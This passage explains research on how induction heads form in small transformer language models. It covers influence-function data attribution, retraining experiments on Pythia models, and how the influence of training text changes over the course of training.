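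As the batch size grew from 4 to 64 sequences, induction heads emerged earlier and the final loss fell. With still larger batches, the final loss rose, while the time of emergence soon stopped changing. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so those with larger batches had fewer updates in which to learn everything else. Because batch size affects both the time of emergence and the final loss, the comparison doesn't show that the time of emergence itself affects the loss.

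### Tracing a head to its training texts

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* works at the level of individual texts. Its researchers estimated how much each text *z* in a stretch of training contributed to one induction head, using an influence function:

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

*L*(*z*) is the loss on the text *z*. The function *f* measures how strongly the head raises the logit of the correct token in repeated random sequences. *H* describes the curvature of the loss, and derivatives are with respect to the head's weights. Slightly increasing the text's contribution to the training loss would change these weights by an amount proportional to $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Multiplying this change by the gradient of *f* gives an estimate of how much it would strengthen the head.

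The formula behind these estimates assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that *H* has an inverse there, and neither is true of a network in the middle of a transition. It also leaves out indirect effects, so it doesn't count the effect of a text that helps the induction head only by improving the previous-token head. The researchers therefore checked the estimates by retraining four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, on the original data in the original order.

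Ignoring the gradients from the most influential texts, at most about 10% of the total, made the induction head form later or more weakly. Repeating those texts made it form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random texts had little effect. The head eventually reached a similar strength whether the influential texts were removed or repeated, so they affected how fast it developed more than whether it did.

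The most influential texts were highly repetitive, and many looked like junk. They included XML settings files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, program code, database rows and one text that repeated the same four letters. The top 10% of helpful texts accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. The selected texts also worked better than a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, so repetition doesn't fully explain their effect.

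The researchers then had a language model extract templates from the 2,000 most influential texts for the smallest Pythia model and write programs that generate new text from them. Adding this text during training raised the induction head's score in all four models:

| Parameters | Steps analyzed | Score at the end, normal data | Score at the end, generated text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000–1,999 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
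| 31 million | 0–1,199 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0–999 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0–799 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The gains are modest, and since the scores were still rising, they amount to a head start. In the smallest model, a gain of 0.05 equals roughly 130 training steps at the average rate its score rose. But the largest model gained about as much from only 10,000 generated texts, or about ten steps' worth of data.

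The table also qualifies Aoyama and colleagues' finding that model size doesn't matter. All four models in the table had the same batch and context size, but the smallest needed about 2,000 steps to reach a score that the largest exceeded in 800. The two results are compatible because Aoyama and colleagues only used models with at least 50 million parameters, and dated the start of the rise instead of its end.

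In the 160-million-parameter model, removing data weakened some heads while others grew stronger. One head's score fell by 0.26. A large effect on one head therefore need not mean an equally large effect on the model's ability to do induction. The researchers also ranked texts for models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models, so the causal evidence covers only models with up to 160 million parameters.

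### No sign of a trigger

If particular documents set off the transition, the influential texts should cluster around it. The researchers divided steps 1,000 to 2,000 of the smallest model's training into 100-step intervals and found the influential texts spread evenly across them. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it sounds, because Pythia's training data is shuffled, so texts of any kind should be spread fairly evenly.

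In a better test, the researchers replaced the influential texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the head was forming, with influential texts from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three replacements worked and did clearly better than random texts, so the texts that the model happened to read during the transition were not special.

The most drastic experiment discarded the gradients from a random 95% of the texts in the window, and the head's score still rose noticeably. A random cut of that size would have removed nearly all of any small set of texts, so no such set can have been essential.

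The researchers conclude that the head develops by steady accumulation, and that the transition follows once the number of training tokens reaches a critical level. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. If only the number of tokens mattered, ignoring 95% of them should have almost stopped the head's development. But a random 5% of a batch still gives the right gradient on average, with more noise. Using it is like training with about 51 texts per batch instead of 1,024, which by Aoyama and colleagues' formula should slow progress per update only to about a third of the normal rate. The accumulation is therefore better described as change in the weights than as a count of tokens.

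### The same text can matter more later

The effect of a text also depends on the state of the network when it is trained on that text. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't require the network to be at a minimum of the loss, or the inverse of *H*, to measure how influence changes during training. From each checkpoint, they made many small random changes to the weights and recorded the losses on pairs of tokens. If changes that lower the loss on one token also tend to lower it on the other, training on the first should help the network predict the second.

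In one experiment, researchers trained a 14-million-parameter Pythia model from scratch, saved it every 100 steps and tested it on random sequences whose second half repeated the first. No two sequences had any tokens in common, so only a general ability to use repetition could connect them. The influence between the second halves of different sequences rose suddenly, peaked and then levelled off, while the influence between the first halves showed no such change. The induction heads' scores began to rise just before the influence did, so the influence was not an early sign of the transition.

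Lee and colleagues also gave induction patterns extra weight at different times during training. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the circuit was beginning to form than it did earlier. The effect of a constant supply of useful text can therefore change as training progresses.

Lee and colleagues use singular learning theory to link a peak in influence to a switch between two competing solutions, but the peak doesn't require a switch. In the earlier model of two parts that both start at 0.01, making the training signal 1% stronger throughout strengthens the circuit by about 0.0005 at time 2.3, during the plateau, and by about 0.023, or 50 times as much, at time 4.6, in the middle of the drop. Lee and colleagues also found peaks in a two-layer linear network, which follows the same kind of equation.

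All three accounts include hidden growth inside the network, so each would explain why behavior changes suddenly while the data stays steady. Repetitive text could speed up the slowest part of the circuit, strengthen several parts that help one another, or build up a new solution until it displaces an old one. In each case, more repetitive text would make the transition happen earlier, so neither the suddenness nor the effect of repetition would distinguish between the accounts.

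The effect of timing is somewhat more informative. Under coupled growth, extra repetition should do little while the parts are weak. Under strict conjunctive completion, early repetition should help just as much as later repetition if it trains the slowest part, but not if that part learns from something else. Under reorganization, early repetition could also have a weak effect if the older solution leaves little for the new circuit to improve. None of these studies tracked an older solution while changing the data, so they cannot distinguish completion from reorganization.
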